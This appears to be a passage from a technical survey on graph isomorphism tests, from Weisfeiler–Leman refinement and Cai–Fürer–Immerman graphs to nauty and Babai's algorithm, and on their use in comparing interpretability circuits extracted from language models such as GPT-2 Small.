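For k of 2 or more, k-WL colours ordered lists of k nodes. In each round, for each list and every node x in the graph, it puts x into each of the k positions in turn and records the colours of the k resulting lists. *The k-Dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm* (Immerman and Sengupta, 2019) gives a version that takes on the order of nᵏ⁺¹ log n steps for a graph of n nodes and fixed k. For 2-WL, that is about seven million steps for 100 nodes and 1.3 × 10¹³ for 10,000, or roughly four hours at a billion steps per second. A million nodes give 10¹² pairs to colour, and the run would take about six hundred years at the same speed.

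The number of rounds also matters, since a simple implementation of 2-WL takes about n³ steps per round. There are n² pairs and each round splits at least one class, so 2-WL stops within n² − 1 rounds. Döring and Neuen (2026), in *The Classical Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm Stabilizes in O(n) Rounds*, prove that it stops within 5(n − 1) rounds, which is optimal up to a constant factor. They represent each colour class as a matrix of zeros and ones and track the space of matrices that the classes generate. This space grows in every round, and its algebraic structure limits how often it can grow.

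For graphs with n nodes, refinement cannot change the answer after 5(n − 1) rounds. For 10,000 nodes, this lowers the bound from about a hundred million rounds to about fifty thousand. The bound matters only when the two graphs' colour counts stay equal, because unequal counts after any round prove that the graphs are not isomorphic.

Fast matrix multiplication helps only with short runs. *Can We Break Fine-Grained and NP-Hardness Barriers…* (Dorfman, Herold and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised implementation by Skresanov that performs r rounds in about r times the time of one matrix multiplication. At the new exponent, each round would take about n^2.25 steps. A full run of 5(n − 1) rounds would therefore take about n^3.25 steps, more than Immerman and Sengupta's version needs.

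Higher-dimensional WL can take many more rounds. For fixed k ≥ 3, Döring and Neuen's upper bound grows as n^(k−1), and Grohe, Lichter and colleagues constructed graphs on which k-WL needs at least on the order of n^(k/2) rounds (*Compressing CFI Graphs and Lower Bounds for the Weisfeiler-Leman Refinements*, 2023).

If k can grow with the graph, deciding whether k-WL separates two graphs becomes much harder. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on Quantifier Depth and Weisfeiler-Leman Refinement Steps* (2016) records a conjecture that this problem is as hard as any solvable in exponential time, though at the time nobody had shown it to be even NP-hard. In *Computational complexity of the Weisfeiler-Leman dimension*, Lichter, Raßmann and Schweitzer (2024) proved that deciding whether k-WL fails to separate two graphs is co-NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method is unlikely to exist. The *OpenAI Math Collection*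 (2026), a catalogue of papers written by an unreleased OpenAI model, includes a group of results on the computational complexity of Weisfeiler–Leman refinement. Immerman and Sengupta's running time still holds for a fixed k, such as 2 or 3.

### Two graphs that 2-WL cannot separate

The standard counterexample for 2-WL is a pair of 16-node graphs. In the 4 × 4 rook's graph, the nodes are the squares of a 4 × 4 chessboard, and an edge joins two squares if they lie in the same row or column. The Shrikhande graph has the same nodes, but the board wraps around in both directions. Each square is joined to the squares directly left, right, above and below it, and to its two neighbours along one fixed diagonal direction.

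In both graphs, every node has six neighbours, and any two nodes have exactly two neighbours in common, whether or not they share an edge. Graphs with this kind of uniformity are called strongly regular, and 2-WL never adds to its three starting colours on them. If nodes v and w share an edge, then two of the other 14 nodes are neighbours of both, three are neighbours of v only, three of w only, and six of neither. These counts are the same for every such pair in either graph. The counts for pairs without an edge are also constant, so 2-WL never gives any pair a new colour.

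The graphs are not isomorphic, however. In the rook's graph, the six neighbours of a square form two triangles, one from its row and one from its column. In the Shrikhande graph, the six neighbours of a node form a ring. Counting four-node motifs also distinguishes the two graphs, which 2-WL cannot do. The rook's graph has eight sets of four mutually connected nodes, one for each row and column, while the Shrikhande graph has none.

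Motif counting isn't the stronger method in general. Grochow and Urisman (2026) explain in *Geometric Complexity Theory and Graph Isomorphism* that the census of small subgraphs is only the starting colouring of a Weisfeiler–Leman test of comparable dimension. Refinement then adds information that the census lacks.

### The Cai–Fürer–Immerman graphs

Since 3-WL separates the Shrikhande graph from the rook's graph, one might hope that some fixed dimension works for all graphs. Jin-Yi Cai, Martin Fürer and Neil Immerman showed in 1992 that none does. Their construction turns a set of equations into a pair of graphs. Lichter and Vinall-Smeeth (2026), in *An Almost-tight Size Lower Bound for Bounded Treewidth Homomorphism-Distinguishability*, describe a version that is easy to carry out by hand:

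1. Choose a base graph. The smallest interesting one has four nodes, each connected to the other three, so it has six edges.
2. Give every edge of the base graph a variable that can be 0 or 1.
3. Give every node of the base graph an equation, which requires the three variables on its edges to have an even sum.
4. Create one new node for each way of satisfying each equation. The solutions of a single equation are 000, 011, 101 and 110, so the four equations produce 16 new nodes.
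5. Any two equations have one variable in common. Draw an edge between two nodes from different equations if they give that variable the same value. This completes the plain graph.
6. For the twisted graph, repeat the construction, but require one of the four sums to be odd. The solutions of that equation are 001, 010, 100 and 111.

Four mutually connected nodes must come from four different equations and agree on every variable, so together they solve the whole system. The plain system has eight solutions, so the plain graph has eight such sets. The twisted system has no solutions, because adding up its four equations counts every variable twice, which gives an even total, but one odd sum and three even ones add up to an odd total. The twisted graph therefore has no such sets, and the two graphs are not isomorphic. The plain graph is the rook's graph and the twisted graph is the Shrikhande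 graph.

Refinement fails on this construction because relabelling nodes can move the odd equation without changing any edges. Suppose that equation e is odd, equation f is even, and they share the variable v. Swapping 0 and 1 in the position of v in the nodes of both equations makes e even and f odd. Nodes that agreed on v still agree, and nodes that disagreed still disagree, so every edge is preserved. Repeating the swap can move the odd equation along any path in the base graph.

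Lichter and Vinall-Smeeth recall that k-WL is equivalent to a game in which one player looks for a mismatch between k + 1 nodes of one graph and k + 1 nodes of the other, replacing one at a time. Those nodes come from at most k + 1 equations. If the base graph is well enough connected, the other player can always move the odd equation to one outside the current selection, so the first player finds no mismatch. With the four-node base graph, 2-WL compares three nodes at a time, which always leaves a fourth equation free. But 3-WL compares four nodes at a time and can cover all four equations at once, so it separates the graphs.

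Larger base graphs produce pairs that k-WL cannot distinguish even at larger k. According to Lichter and colleagues, for every k there is a graph that k-WL fails to identify, with at most three edges at each node and a number of nodes proportional to k. Grochow and Urisman point out that the k needed for the worst pairs grows in proportion to n, and that running k-WL with that k would take longer than trying all n! relabellings.

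We can also build feed-forward examples by numbering the equations, using each equation's number as the type of its nodes, and pointing every edge from the lower number to the higher. This gives two acyclic, labelled graphs with 16 nodes each that 2-WL still fails to separate. Whether training ever produces circuits like these is an empirical question, but no proof that relies on k-WL alone can cover all circuits.

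### Homomorphism counts

Most of these fingerprints are special cases of one idea. The fingerprint of a graph G is its number of homomorphisms, or edge-preserving maps, from each graph F in some chosen collection. For undirected graphs without labels, the choice of collection determines its power:

- Stars determine the degree sequence. A star with j leaves has Σ dʲ homomorphisms into G, where the sum runs over the degrees d of G's nodes.
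- Rings determine the spectrum. A ring of j nodes has Σ λʲ homomorphisms into G, where the sum runs over the eigenvalues λ. A ring of four has 144 homomorphisms into the undirected version of A and 160 into that of B.
- Trees determine the result of colour refinement, so every tree has equally many homomorphisms into A and into B.

Lovász's theorem, that the collection of all graphs F is complete, has a short proof. Every homomorphism from F to G merges some nodes of F (possibly none), then maps the resulting graph into G without merging any more. We can therefore count the homomorphisms by adding up the merge-free maps into G for each way of merging F's nodes. Working up from the smallest F, we can solve these sums for the merge-free counts. So if G and H have equal homomorphism counts for every F, they also have equal merge-free counts.

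Now let F be G itself. The map that leaves every node in place is a merge-free map from G to G, so there is also at least one from G to H. By the same argument, there is at least one from H to G. The two graphs must then have the same numbers of nodes and edges, so any merge-free map between them is an isomorphism.

The proof uses every F with up to n nodes. For n = 100, there are more than 10¹³⁰⁰ of these, so nobody can compute the complete fingerprint. Restricting F to graphs of low treewidth makes each count feasible. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. A graph has treewidth at most k if we can cover it with overlapping groups of at most k + 1 nodes, arranged in a tree so that every edge lies inside some group and the groups containing any given node form a connected part of the tree. Trees have treewidth 1, rings 2, and four mutually connected nodes 3. Counting the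 homomorphisms from one small tree to G takes time proportional to the number of edges in G, and counting them from one small F of treewidth k takes at most about nᵏ⁺¹ steps.

By a theorem that Lichter and Vinall-Smeeth credit to Zdeněk Dvořák, two graphs have equal values of these counts for every F of treewidth at most k exactly when k-WL fails to separate them. This explains why 3-WL separates the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph, since they contain different numbers of groups of four mutually connected nodes, a pattern of treewidth 3. The theorem also shows that 2-WL is at least as strong as the degree sequence and the undirected spectrum combined, because stars and rings have treewidth at most 2.

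Despite the equivalence, homomorphism counts cannot always replace k-WL in practice, because the graph F needed to distinguish a pair can be too large to write down. For every k of 3 or more, Lichter and Vinall-Smeeth construct pairs of graphs with about n nodes that k-WL separates in polynomial time, but for which every distinguishing F of treewidth at most k has at least 2^(c·n^(k/2)) nodes, for some constant c > 0. Their construction connects two long grids of equations by a series of crossings. The contradiction in the equations can switch grids at each crossing, so F must branch there to cover both possibilities, and its size grows exponentially.

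### Which fingerprints are affordable

The table compares the fingerprints on sparse graphs with about ten edges per node. Its running times assume a billion steps per second and ignore constant factors. Here n is the number of nodes, m the number of edges and d a typical node's number of neighbours. A hub is a node with far more than d neighbours.

Running time is a poor reason to choose a weak fingerprint for circuits of the size that researchers usually extract. On a pruned attribution graph with 500 nodes, 2-WL takes about a second and 3-WL about ten minutes. Fewer tests are practical on unpruned graphs. At a million nodes, colour refinement is the strongest general test in the table that remains practical whether or not the graph has hubs.

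| Fingerprint | Approximate steps | A pair it fails to separate | A and B | 100 nodes | 10,000 nodes | 1,000,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree sequence | m + n log n | Parallel and sequential two-head circuits | Same | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Directed spectrum | None (always zeros) | Any two acyclic graphs of equal size | Same | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Undirected spectrum | n³ | Star K₁,₄; ring of four plus an isolated node | Different | Yes | Minutes | No |
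| Three-node motifs | n·d² | Circuits A and B | Same | Yes | Yes | Only without hubs |
| Four-node motifs | n·d³ | One ring of six units; two rings of three | Different | Yes | Only without large hubs | Only without hubs |
| Colour refinement (1-WL) | m log n | Ring of six; two triangles | Same | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2-WL | n³ log n | Rook's graph; Shrikhande graph | Different | Yes | Hours | No |
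| 3-WL | n⁴ log n | Cai–Fürer–Immerman pair from five mutually connected base nodes | Different | Yes | No | No |
| Homomorphism counts, small trees | m for each tree | Circuits A and B | Same | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Homomorphism counts, all graphs | Out of reach | None | Different | No | No | No |

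## Complete tests, and the graphs on which cheap tests are complete

Every fingerprint that takes little compute fails to distinguish some pair of non-isomorphic graphs, but programs that compute a complete invariant have existed for decades and are fast on most inputs. They compute a canonical form, a relabelled copy of the graph. McKay and Piperno (2013), in *Practical graph isomorphism, II*, define it by two conditions: the copy must be isomorphic to the original, and every relabelling of the original must produce the same copy. Two graphs are therefore isomorphic exactly when their canonical forms are identical.

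Canonical forms make it easier to find duplicates in large collections. Testing every pair among 1,000 circuits takes 499,500 tests, whereas a program can compute 1,000 canonical forms and sort them. Equal forms also provide a certificate, because applying the first circuit's relabelling and then reversing the second's gives an explicit node mapping that anyone can check.

### How nauty and Traces work

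The best-known program is nauty, which McKay first wrote in the late 1970s. Traces is a newer program that comes with it. Both build a search tree:

1. Run colour refinement until the colours are stable.
2. If every node now has its own colour, the order of the colours numbers the nodes. Renumber the graph accordingly and save the result as a candidate.
3. Otherwise, pick a class of nodes that are still tied, using a rule that ignores the nodes' names.
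4. Start one branch for each node in that class. In each branch, give that node a colour of its own and go back to step 1.
5. When all the branches have ended, keep the candidate that comes last in a fixed ordering.

Relabelling the input relabels the tree but doesn't change the set of candidates, so the same candidate always wins.

In circuit A, four AND units read neighbouring pairs of inputs around a ring, and refinement leaves all four inputs tied. If the program gives x1 its own colour, units 1 and 4 separate from units 2 and 3 because they read x1. The input x3 shares no unit with x1, so it separates from x2 and x4. Giving x2 its own colour then breaks every remaining tie. The program has four choices at the first step and two at the second, so the full tree has eight leaves.

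All eight ends yield the same candidate, because A has eight automorphisms, which are relabellings that leave the graph unchanged. They are the rotations and reflections of the ring. The programs use automorphisms to prune the tree. Whenever two ends yield the same candidate, the program has found an automorphism, and it can skip any branch that this automorphism maps onto one it has already explored. For circuit A, three ends are enough:

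- Choosing x1 then x2, and x1 then x4, reveals the reflection that swaps x2 and x4.
- Choosing x2 then x1 reveals the reflection that swaps x1 with x2 and x3 with x4.
- Combining these two reflections can move x1 to any other input, so the branches that start with x3 and x4 can only repeat earlier candidates.

The programs also drop a branch as soon as its colours show that it cannot produce the canonical labelling. The same kind of comparison separates A from circuit B, whose units come in identical pairs. Giving one input in B its own colour reveals a second input that feeds exactly the same two units. No two inputs in A feed the same two units, so a single step beyond plain refinement tells the circuits apart.

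Traces searches level by level and keeps only the best nodes on each level, while nauty follows each branch to its end before starting the next. Traces also follows one random path from each node down to a leaf to find automorphisms early. In McKay and Piperno's tests, nauty was generally faster on small graphs, and Traces was faster on most of the difficult graph families, sometimes dramatically.

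Neither nauty nor Traces is fast on every graph. In *An exponential lower bound for Individualization-Refinement algorithms for Graph Isomorphism* (2017), Neuen and Schweitzer constructed graphs and proved that every individualization-refinement program takes exponential time on them, provided that its refinement step is no stronger than k-WL for some fixed k. The result applies to nauty, Traces and their main competitors. Using automorphisms can shrink the search tree by at most a factor equal to the number of automorphisms, and these graphs have too few for that to help.

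### How hard the general problem is

Graph isomorphism is in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. Here the proof is the node mapping. Nobody knows whether the problem is also in P, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and nobody has proved it NP-complete, meaning at least as hard as every other problem in NP.

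In 1983, Luks proved that exp(O(√(n log n))) steps are enough to test whether two graphs with n nodes are isomorphic, and this remained the best general bound for three decades. *Graph Isomorphism in Quasipolynomial Time* (Babai, 2015) lowered it to exp((log n)^O(1)), which grows far more slowly than an exponential but can still outgrow every polynomial. In 2017, Babai replaced a faulty recursive step to restore the bound. Harald Helfgott's account of the corrected algorithm gives an explicit bound of exp(O((log n)³)).

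Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz (2026) improved the bound again in November 2026. In *Deterministic n^O(log n) Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions*, they proved a bound of exp(O((log n)²)), or n^O(log n). Du had stated this bound in an earlier preprint, but Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz give an infinite family of graphs on which one of the preprint's tests fails.

All these algorithms build on an idea of Luks. The algorithm stores the relabellings that are still possible as a permutation group, described by a few generators instead of a full list, and splits the problem into smaller ones. This stalls when the group can produce every even shuffle (one made of an even number of swaps) of a large set of labels. Babai got past this by testing small sets of these labels. If every even shuffle of a small set extends to a symmetry of the whole graph, the algorithm can use those symmetries;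 otherwise, it has found an asymmetry that narrows the search. Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz show that test sets of constant size are enough, provided each subproblem keeps the progress made in earlier steps.

These bounds matter to theory more than to anyone with circuits to compare. With a hidden constant of 1, n^(log n) is about 6 × 10¹⁶ steps for a graph of 500 nodes, or roughly two years at a billion steps per second. The new algorithm also returns an isomorphism and generators for the automorphisms, not a canonical form. (Babai has a separate quasipolynomial algorithm for canonical forms.)

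As of December 2026, nobody appears to have proved that graph isomorphism is in P. The *OpenAI Math Collection*, which settled many other open problems in October, lists no such result. *Color Refinement Distinguishes Connected Rooted Outerplanar Graphs* (Coste, Csikós and Viennot, 2026), dated 16 November, still describes the problem as open in both directions.

Most theorists doubt that graph isomorphism is NP-complete. McKay and Piperno give the standard reason, that its NP-completeness would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard problem classes above NP that theorists expect to be distinct. A second argument was that Babai's algorithm would then solve every problem in NP in quasipolynomial time, contradicting the exponential-time hypothesis, but OpenAI has recently disproved that hypothesis. Quasipolynomial algorithms for all of NP would still be a great surprise.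 The new algorithm for logical satisfiability that Computational Complexity describes takes about 2^(n log log n/√(log n)) steps for n variables, which is far more than quasipolynomial.

### Heuristics and optimisation

Some newer methods replace the branching search. *Finding graph isomorphisms in heated spaces in almost no time* (Najem and Mouawad, 2026) simulates heat spreading through each graph and groups nodes by how quickly their heat dies away. If ties remain, the method attaches small extra structures to matching nodes in both graphs and repeats the simulation. It then builds a mapping and checks it on the original graphs. The method resolved every graph family tested, including Cai–Fürer–Immerman graphs. A mapping that passes the check proves that the graphs are isomorphic, but failing to find one doesn't prove that they aren't.

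Another approach treats the mapping as an unknown matrix X, with a 1 in row u and column v if node u maps to node v. If M and M′ are the adjacency matrices of the two graphs, the isomorphisms are exactly the solutions of MX = XM′ in which every entry of X is 0 or 1 and every row and column sums to 1. Any such X that a solver finds certifies that the graphs are isomorphic. If the solver rules out every possible X, the graphs are not isomorphic, but this may take exponential time.

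Allowing fractions makes the equations easy to solve but weakens the test. In *Recent Advances on the Graph Isomorphism Problem*, Grohe and Neuen (2020) recount Tinhofer's theorem that a fractional solution exists exactly when colour refinement fails to separate the graphs. Circuits A and B, for example, have a fractional solution that maps a quarter of each input in A to every input in B, a quarter of each unit to every unit, and the output to the output.

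### Graphs on which cheap tests are complete

Coste and colleagues separate two ways in which a fast test can be complete. Colour refinement identifies a graph G if it separates G from every graph that is not isomorphic to it. It distinguishes a class of graphs if it separates every non-isomorphic pair within that class. For instance, it distinguishes the class of single rings, because rings of different lengths have different numbers of nodes. But it doesn't identify the ring of six nodes, which it cannot separate from two disjoint triangles.

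If refinement identifies circuit G, any circuit with the same result is isomorphic to G. If refinement only distinguishes non-isomorphic circuits within a class, equal results prove isomorphism only when both circuits belong to that class.

Grohe and Neuen list several families that a Weisfeiler–Leman test of fixed dimension identifies:

- Colour refinement identifies all forests (trees and collections of trees). It also identifies almost all large random graphs.
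- 2-WL identifies almost all regular graphs of a given degree, on which colour refinement is useless.
- 3-WL identifies all planar graphs, which are those that someone can draw on paper without crossing edges. Whether 2-WL is enough is an open question.
- k-WL identifies all graphs of treewidth at most k.

A class of graphs can have a fast isomorphism algorithm even if none of these tests is complete on it. No fixed k is enough even for graphs with three edges at each node, but Luks's method tests isomorphism in n^O(d) steps for graphs with at most d edges at any node, which is polynomial for any fixed d. For large d, the November 2026 result of Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz gives a much better bound of n^O(log d).

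Large circuits rarely belong to these classes. A planar graph with 500 nodes has at most 1,494 edges, but a pruned attribution graph of that size can have tens of thousands. With 20,000 edges, its nodes would have 80 neighbours on average, so Luks's bound would not help either. Small circuits are more likely to qualify. For example, A and B are both planar.

Giving even one node its own colour can make a fast test complete. An outerplanar graph can be drawn without crossings and with every node on the outer edge. Colour refinement can't distinguish some pairs of non-isomorphic connected outerplanar graphs, but Coste and colleagues prove that it distinguishes all of them once a single node, the root, has its own colour. Their proof rebuilds the graph from its final colours, so it also yields a canonical form in nearly linear time. If no node is a natural choice of root, a program can try every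 node and compare the two graphs' lists of results, which also separates all non-isomorphic outerplanar graphs. However, a root isn't enough for graphs of treewidth 2.

### When every node gets its own colour

A researcher doesn't need to know which class a circuit belongs to if refinement gives every node a different colour. McKay and Piperno call such a colouring discrete. If the other circuit ends up with the same colours, the only candidate for an isomorphism is the mapping that pairs each node with the node of the same colour.

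The candidate is always an isomorphism. In a stable colouring, two nodes with the same colour have the same number of neighbours in every other colour. With one node per colour in each circuit, that number is 0 or 1, so an edge is present in one circuit exactly when its counterpart is present in the other. A program can confirm this independently by checking each edge once. If the two circuits end up with different colours, they are not isomorphic.

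Some ties are also harmless. In circuit B, units 1 and 2 receive the same inputs and feed the same output, so a mapping can swap them. If only such twins remain tied, a mapping is easy to write down. McKay and Piperno recommend merging twins before the search and recording their number in the colour of the merged node.

### Anchored inputs and distinct weights

Two whole neural networks are easy to compare exactly, because their inputs have names and the weights within each network are nearly all different. For example, sorting the neurons by their incoming weights puts both the three-neuron network in the first section and its reordered copy in the order (0, 1), (1, −1), (1, 0), with outgoing weights 5, −3 and 2. The two networks are therefore isomorphic.

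The same procedure works layer by layer in a deeper network. An isomorphism must leave the named inputs in place and preserve every weight, so it can send a first-layer neuron only to a neuron with the same list of incoming weights. If no two neurons in the layer share a list, each neuron's list identifies it. The first layer's neurons can then serve as named inputs to the second layer, and so on up to the output. If a list appears in only one of the two networks, no isomorphism exists. The comparison takes one pass over the weights and one sort per layer.

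In a transformer, the names start from the vocabulary. Each coordinate of the residual stream receives one weight from every token, and this list of tens of thousands of weights serves as its name. After training from a random start, two coordinates are very unlikely to have the same list.

Without any names, the comparison can be as hard as graph isomorphism. Given any graph, we can build a circuit with an unnamed input for each node and an unnamed AND unit for each edge. Each unit reads the two inputs that correspond to the ends of its edge. Two inputs share a unit exactly when the original nodes share an edge, so two such circuits are isomorphic exactly when the original graphs are. These circuits are bipartite, because every connection runs between an input and a unit. A fast isomorphism test for unnamed bipartite circuits would therefore give a fast test for all graphs.

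This construction turns a ring of four nodes into circuit A, once an output is added. Naming the output doesn't help, because every unit feeds it. Naming the inputs settles the case of A and B, but it isn't enough in general. If every first-layer neuron receives every input with a weight of 1, the input names don't help tell the neurons apart, and the wiring between the first and second layers could still encode any graph. The easy case requires both names and distinct weights.

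### Which situation extracted circuits are in

Attribution graphs for the same prompt are in the easy case if the two models share a vocabulary. Their token and logit nodes have names, and their edges have unrounded weights. Since edges run only from input to output, features can be named in order, starting from the tokens. A feature can be named if it keeps even one edge from a named node, as long as no other edge from that node has the same weight. Pruning therefore shouldn't reintroduce many ties.

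ACDC circuits record the wiring but not the weights, so two heads that read from the same places may stay tied. Using layer numbers could break some ties, but it assumes that corresponding heads are in the same layer. That assumption is risky because the positions of Trott's previous-token heads varied between training runs. A complete search is safer and takes little compute at this size. The year circuit in GPT-2 Small has 68 edges, and McKay's program could already handle highly regular graphs with hundreds of nodes in 1980.

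The circuits that *Zoom In* described in image models may have no anchored nodes, because their "inputs" are features from the middle of the network. This is the hardest case in theory, but it is not an obstacle in practice because these circuits often have fewer than a dozen features. Eleven features have only about 40 million orderings, which a computer can try one by one.

### Why exact tests almost always fail on trained weights

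Precise weights make exact matching easy, but they also make it nearly useless for networks trained separately. Suppose one training run produces a neuron with incoming weights (1, 0), and a second run produces one with weights (0.98, 0.03) in its place. An exact search for (1, 0) in the second network finds nothing, so the test correctly returns "not isomorphic", which is also what it would return for two networks with nothing in common.

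Rounding helps only to a limited extent, because it can separate weights that are nearly equal. Rounded to one decimal place, 0.98 and 0.03 match weights of 1.0 and 0.0 in the other circuit. But 0.949 and 0.951 become 0.9 and 1.0, although they differ by only 0.002. Suppose that 99.9 per cent of corresponding weights round to the same value and that the failures are independent. In a circuit with 10,000 edges, all the weights would then agree in only about one in 22,000 comparisons. Coarser rounding makes agreement more likely, but it also brings back ties between nodes.

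Exact tests suit objects whose parts either match or don't. Grochow and Urisman recount that engineers relied on graph isomorphism for many years to lay out electronic circuits, until equivalence checkers based on logic solvers replaced it. An exact test can also show that one network file is a shuffled copy of another. For networks trained from different random starts, researchers need approximate matching.

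## Graph fingerprints measured on language-model circuits

A graph kernel compares fingerprints in a way that allows for small differences. It turns each graph into a list of numbers, such as how often each motif or colour occurs, and scores two graphs by how similar their lists are. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri tested such kernels on graphs built from GPT-2 Small.

### How patching results become a graph

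The model's task is indirect object identification. For example, it should name Alice after "Alice gave Bob a book. Bob thanked". For each prompt, Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri made a corrupted version that breaks this behaviour. They ran the model on the corrupted prompt, replaced one node's value with its value from the original prompt, and recorded the change in the correct name's logit as the node's patch effect.

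Each node is the residual stream at one layer and one token position, so 12 layers and 10 positions give 120 nodes. Heads and MLPs are not separate nodes. The weight of an edge from one node to a later one is the correlation between their patch effects across the prompts. Each node keeps its five strongest outgoing edges, whether positive or negative.

An edge therefore means that two nodes tend to matter on the same prompts. This is weaker than the wiring in an ACDC circuit, because two nodes can be correlated without either influencing the other. To check for influence, Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri took the 50 top-ranked edges and patched the nodes at both ends on new prompts. The average influence on the later node's activity was 0.373, compared with 0.122 for random edges. But restoring the earlier node as well as the later one added no more to the model's answer than it did for random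 edges (0.018 compared with 0.073, with a very wide spread). The strong edges seem to mark influence inside the model, but not necessarily influence that matters for the task.

### Telling two corruptions apart

The main test compares two ways of corrupting the prompts, replacing one name with an unrelated name or swapping the two names. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri generated 100 prompt pairs for each. They repeatedly resampled these pairs to make 32 training graphs per corruption, and built the test graphs from prompts not used in the training graphs. A linear classifier then predicted which corruption had produced each test graph.

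The table gives its accuracy with different features, where guessing scores 0.500. The edge-slot features have 14,280 entries, one for each ordered pair of named nodes, and each entry records whether that edge is present and its sign. The balanced pair replaces one corruption with another that gives the same name counts.

| Features | GPT-2 Small, original pair | GPT-2 Small, balanced pair | DistilGPT-2, original pair | Unchanged by relabelling? |
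|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.552 | Yes |
| Three-node motifs | 0.760 | 1.000 | 0.672 | Yes |
| Colour refinement | 0.912 | 1.000 | 0.688 | No |
| Named edge slots, signed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | No |
| Edge slots after shuffling edges | 0.505 | 0.500 | 0.495 | No |
| Raw patch effects, no graph | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | No |
| Prompt text only | 1.000 | 0.550 | – | Not a graph |

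The shuffled control randomly reassigns the edges' targets but keeps their weights. Accuracy then falls to chance, so the edge-slot features depend on which nodes the edges connect.

The prompt-only control is more damaging because it separates the original pair perfectly without using any of the model's internals. It can do this because the two corruptions leave different numbers of each name in the prompt. A perfect score on this pair therefore can't show that the graphs captured anything about the mechanism. When the name counts are balanced, the prompt-only classifier falls to 0.550, while the graph features still separate the two corruptions.

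The balanced pair also undermines the ranking of the fingerprints. On the original pair, named edges seem far more informative than the overall shape of the graph, but on the balanced pair even the spectrum gives perfect accuracy. Noise may explain part of the difference. In a single run with 500 prompts per corruption, spectral accuracy on the original pair rose from 0.500 to 0.912 and motif accuracy from 0.760 to 0.995.

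The graphs also did not beat the 120 raw patch effects used to build them. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri ran a harder test with four conditions, two from the name task and two in which the model copies repeated tokens. Guessing scores 0.250. The raw effects scored 0.758, signed edge slots 0.750 and colour refinement 0.708. When a year-completion task replaced one of the name conditions, colour refinement fell to 0.594, while the prompt text alone scored 0.763. The graphs compress the patching results and make them easier to inspect, but there is no evidence in these tests that they add information.

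### Why high accuracy is not a match between circuits

Each test uses graphs from only one model. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri repeated the whole procedure on DistilGPT-2, a smaller, six-layer relative of GPT-2, training and testing a new classifier on its graphs. This replicates the procedure without comparing DistilGPT-2's graphs with GPT-2 Small's. The edge-slot features would not allow a direct comparison, because DistilGPT-2's 66 nodes give 4,290 slots and there is no rule for pairing them with the 14,280 in GPT-2 Small.

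Colour refinement normally doesn't depend on node names, but here it does too. Each node's starting colour is its layer, token position and type, and no two nodes in these graphs share all three, so every node starts with its own colour. The rounds then only record which named nodes are its neighbours, their neighbours, and so on. If one edge changes, the colours at both its ends change, and the change spreads with each round. In the edge-slot features, it affects only the slots for the edges involved. This may be why colour refinement does worse, and why it is sensitive to how the edges are defined. When edges were defined by partial correlations, which are meant to remove the effect of shared causes, colour refinement's accuracy on the original pair fell from 0.912 to 0.552, while edge slots stayed at 0.990.

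Only the spectral and motif features would be unchanged by the relabelling needed to compare separately trained networks. They are also the two weakest graph features in the table on the original pair.

Classification accuracy is also different from a collision rate. The classifier only has to find a consistent difference between two given conditions. It can do this even when graphs from the same condition have different fingerprints, as resampled graphs often will. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri point out that the many graphs in the main test are resamples of only two conditions, so the accuracies don't measure generalisation across independent circuits.

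### Fingerprints of attribution graphs

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, used graph fingerprints to detect reasoning errors. They had Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, solve problems in written steps, and drew an attribution graph for each step. Each graph's fingerprint includes overall statistics (such as the number of active features), the strength of those features, and measures of the wiring (such as density and centrality). A classifier uses the fingerprint to predict whether the step is wrong.

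The main score, AUROC, is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The classifier scored 92.5 per cent on arithmetic, where the best method without graphs scored 76.5. It scored 75.9 on Boolean logic and 70.2 on school mathematics problems. The fingerprints clearly contain information about the computation, but it transfers poorly between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.0 on the school problems, and one trained on the school problems scored 45.8 on Boolean logic.

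The wiring measures also contributed least. Removing them lowered the arithmetic score only to 90.9, while removing the feature strengths lowered it to 88.3. In one case, Zhao and colleagues corrected an error by switching off a single feature associated with multiplication. To find that feature, they needed to know what it stood for, and a fingerprint of unlabelled wiring omits that information. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) takes a similar approach to errors in answers based on retrieved documents, summarising attribution graphs with statistics such as density and longest path.

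Circuit similarity can be useful even when it gives little evidence about function. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) compared circuits in image classifiers across styles such as photographs and sketches. Their score is high when a model uses similar circuits for the same class across styles and different circuits for different classes. Across 48 models, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on an unseen style, compared with 0.58 for a standard measure of activation similarity. But Banerjee and colleagues require a good metric to distinguish models that compute the same function through different circuits, so a low score is not evidence that two functions differ.

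*Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares different language models using graphs of their neurons instead of extracted circuits. It trains graph encoders to give similar representations to two models' graphs when both models read the same text. Success on new text shows that the graphs share information about the input, but the models could still process that input with different algorithms.

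### Kernels on sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into features, much as the transcoder behind an attribution graph does with MLP outputs. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) applied a kernel inspired by Weisfeiler–Leman refinement to 2,048 such features from one layer of GPT-2 Small. Each feature has its own graph, whose nodes are up to 30 tokens that often appear near the feature's strong activations. An edge joins two tokens that appear together at least three times.

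Unlike ordinary colour refinement, the kernel gives each node a starting label based on how often its token occurs with the others, then in each of three rounds replaces that label with a rounded average of the neighbours' labels. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues then grouped the features into ten clusters and measured purity, the share of features whose token type, such as symbols or letters, matches the majority in their cluster.

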